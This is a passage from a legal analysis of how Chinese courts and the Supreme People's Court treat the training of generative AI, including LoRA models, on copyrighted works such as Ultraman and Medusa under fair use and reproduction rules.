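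The court concluded that such use can count as fair use if there is no evidence that the AI is intended to use the work's original expression, has affected the work's normal use, or unreasonably harms the owner's lawful interests. Copyright protects original expression, such as the particular design of Ultraman's face and body, but anyone may use the idea of a giant hero who fights monsters.

Under this test, training is lawful by default, and an owner who objects has to produce evidence. That is hard to do against the developer of a large model, who usually knows far more than the owner about its training data. It was easier in this case because the Ultraman models were on public display.

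According to CMS, the court also gave a policy reason for treating the stages of generative AI differently. It reasoned that developing AI takes huge amounts of data, which inevitably include other people's works, so it preferred a lenient standard for data input and training and a stricter one for generating content and using it. Ye and colleagues quote a similar view from Du Changhui, a vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, who said in 2025 that courts should favour access to data during pre-training and the protection of rights once content is generated and spread. Pre-training is a model's first, general training on a large collection of works, which is much broader than what Tentacle AI's users were doing.

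Finally, the court wanted to preserve some lawful uses of the pictures on the platform. Users might study, research or enjoy pictures they had stored there but not shared, and the owner or its licensees might use the service. These uses alone could justify leaving stored pictures in place, because Article 24 of the Copyright Law already permits copying for personal study and enjoyment. If the court needed the argument about training at all, it needed it only for unpublished models and the data used to train them.

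### Whether the argument covers an Ultraman LoRA model

The court's description of training suits a general image generator, which learns from many unrelated pictures. A user who trains a LoRA model only on Ultraman pictures wants it to produce Ultraman. The court ordered the platform to delete the published models because they contained features reflecting the character's original design. It is hard to see how a model could contain those features if the training had extracted only style and general patterns.

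Zhang and Wang explain the difference between general training and targeted fine-tuning with two extreme cases. If all the training pictures show the same work, the finished weights are in effect that work in numerical form, and the training has not transformed anything. If the pictures have nothing in common, the weights can hardly correspond to any one of them. Real models lie between these extremes, and Zhang and Wang admit that neither engineers nor lawyers can say exactly where protected expression turns into unprotected ideas. But Zhang and Wang are confident that the two kinds of training differ clearly in degree. An Ultraman LoRA model is close to the first extreme, although its small size and its reliance on a base model keep it from being a literal copy.

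Li An (2023) uses copyright history to reach a similar distinction in *机器学习的版权规则* (on copyright rules for machine learning). Li An would treat learning from the expression of authors in general as fair use unless owners opt out, but would hold a developer liable for imitating an individual author without a licence. Training for scientific research would be lawful in either case. Under this scheme, most Ultraman LoRA models would need a licence.

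The point about temporary storage is also weaker on these facts. Ye and colleagues would not count works as copies in Chinese law if a computer loads them into memory and clears them after training, but they would count a collection that a developer saves to disk. They cite the Yicha case, in which a company converted web pages for its users and called the copies temporary. The company had kept the converted content on its own servers, and the court found that it infringed the right of reproduction. Tentacle AI's users could store their pictures on the platform, as the Hangzhou court recognised when it protected their private use.

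Harm to the owner depends more on what happens to the model after training. A fan who makes Ultraman pictures at home takes little or nothing from the owner's licensing business, but a published model that gives everyone free Ultraman pictures might well hurt that business. The distinction in the court's orders between published and unpublished material therefore makes good sense.

The judgment seems better read as leaving open whether training on Ultraman pictures was fair use, although 蔡 and 邱 read it as an express finding that training is fair use. The court spoke of what generative AI does "in principle" and said that training "can" be fair use, with an exception where there is evidence of an aim to use the original expression. An Ultraman LoRA model seems to fall within that exception. The broader reading has some support, because the court refused a request about Ultraman data on this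 platform. But it refused because the request was sweeping, and it could do so without deciding that every user who trained an Ultraman model had acted lawfully.

The Hangzhou Internet Court's fair use argument concerned training, not the generated pictures, and the court held that users who published those pictures had infringed. The appeal court did not endorse the argument. According to 蔡 and 邱, it expressly declined to comment on fair use because the licensee had appealed only on unfair competition and related claims. CMS can suggest otherwise because it lists the case under the appeal court, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, and calls it China's first judgment that training is fair use, without saying which court made the remark.

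### The objection from Article 24

Even for general training, the court's argument has a problem under Article 24, which lists twelve permitted uses, such as personal study, and a thirteenth item for "other circumstances" provided by laws and administrative regulations. None of the twelve mentions AI training, and no law or regulation has yet added it. On the ordinary reading of the article, a judge cannot create a new permitted use.

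The article also contains a version of the "three-step test" from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. A use must fall within a specific permitted case, must not affect the normal use of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's lawful interests. The last two conditions appear almost word for word in the Hangzhou court's reasoning, but the court replaced the first with the question of whether the AI's purpose was to use original expression. 蔡 and 邱 conclude that the court found fair use outside the statutory list, and that unlicensed training fails the first condition.

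The best reply relies on Article 8 of a policy document that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2011. In special situations where a use is truly necessary to promote technological innovation and commercial development, a court may consider the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount and quality of what was taken, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. The court may find the use fair if it neither conflicts with normal use of the work nor unreasonably harms the author. The four factors closely follow those in American law, where the list of fair uses is open. According to 蔡 and 邱, some scholars see the influence of the American doctrine in Article 8 and say that the courts applied it in a suit by the writer Wang Shen against Google.

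Others answer that Article 8 begins with an instruction to apply the existing limits and exceptions properly, so the four factors can only help to interpret the listed cases. This is a serious problem for the Hangzhou court, because a policy document cannot override a statute. The legislature also kept a closed list when it amended the fair use provision in 2020, nine years after the document.

Even if the wider reading is right, the condition of necessity would still distinguish general training from the training in this case. A developer can plausibly argue that nobody could build a general image model if every owner had to consent first. It is much harder to argue that innovation requires an unlicensed Ultraman LoRA model, when there is one known owner and a company in Shanghai sells licences.

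Courts can reject fair use even under an open test. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025), a Chinese journal article on the case, contrasts it with the American Westlaw case, where the court rejected fair use under the more flexible American rules. The article favours dealing with training through fair use, but describes the place of fair use in current Chinese law as uncertain and calls for legislation or a judicial interpretation to settle the matter.

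### The Medusa appeal: when training copies a work

A court does not need to apply Article 24 if it finds that training does not copy the work, because there is then no copying to excuse. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court came close to this finding in the Medusa appeal. Ye and colleagues report that the trial court had found that the user reproduced the character's original expression for commercial purposes at every stage, from capturing the images to training, publishing and using the models.

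The appeal court upheld the result but gave a different account of copying, which 蔡 and 邱 quote. It described the right of reproduction as essentially a right of "re-presentation" (再现权), under which copying a work means fixing it in a new form from which people can perceive it again, directly or indirectly. The court held that putting the Medusa pictures into LoRA training infringed this right only when the model generated something substantially similar to them on a user's instruction. Until then, nobody could perceive the work through the model. The court added that a LoRA model retains a low-rank statistical compression of its training pictures, not the pictures themselves, so it may not be able to reproduce them.

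The reasoning that 蔡 and 邱 quote deals neatly with what the model retains, but it does not explain why the earlier copying of the pictures should be allowed. Before training, the user captured images from the series and collected them in a file. The Copyright Law expressly lists digitisation as a way of reproducing a work, and each captured image is a copy in the ordinary sense whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

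On the Hangzhou facts, the Shanghai test would probably have led to a finding of copying for the published LoRA models, because their covers and samples already showed Ultraman. The test would have protected a user who trained a model but never ran it. The outcome is less clear for someone who generates Ultraman pictures but shows them to nobody. The model has reproduced the work, but the court was concerned with other people's access to it, and the exception for personal enjoyment might apply anyway.

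Neither court had to decide the question that matters most to large AI companies. 蔡 and 邱 note that the law is still unsettled when a developer trains its own model on lawfully obtained works and the output does not resemble any one of them. The Hangzhou court's argument for fair use, which it made in a case about users who wanted pictures of Ultraman, would be strongest in that situation.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinions of September 2026

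On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (opinions on trying disputes involving AI), its first general guidance on such cases. Its 24 articles leave open the question of training on copyrighted works. According to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Li Jian, who heads the intellectual property division, said that views on unlicensed training had been too divided for a rule. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) mentions a rule that favours training, but that rule, in Article 6, concerns personal information that is already public.

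*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (Yicai, 2026) summarises a commentary in which the drafters set out both sides. Supporters of free training compared it to human learning and said that it does not usually reproduce works. They also argued that developers could not afford to seek licences from so many scattered owners. Opponents replied that models sometimes reproduce their training works or generate content that competes with them, and that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment. They added that the present fair use provisions leave no room for training. The Hangzhou judgment faces this last objection too, and the Supreme People's Court did not resolve it.

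For now, the court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers to lower courts' questions, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

Under the opinions, an owner in a dispute over generated content must first show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer who denies infringement must then provide facts about where the training data came from, how the model was trained and how it operates. This would ease the burden that the Hangzhou court's test places on owners, at least where a suspicious output gives them a reason to sue.

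Article 12 is close to the Hangzhou approach on providers' liability. According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), courts should weigh the type of service, the features of the industry, the source of the training data, each party's role, the precautions taken and the profits. Article 3 bases liability on fault unless a law provides otherwise. Under the opinions, courts should also distinguish general models from specialised ones when they divide responsibility, which would allow them to treat a LoRA model of a single character more strictly than a base model.

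Article 7 looks more favourable to platforms, because it makes a provider liable if it fails to act promptly after notice. CCTV News (2026) reports in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* that Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained that providers cannot predict, review and intercept every infringing output in advance. The rule would probably not have helped Tentacle AI, because the court presented it mainly as covering personality rights, such as reputation and privacy, and left copyright to Article 12.
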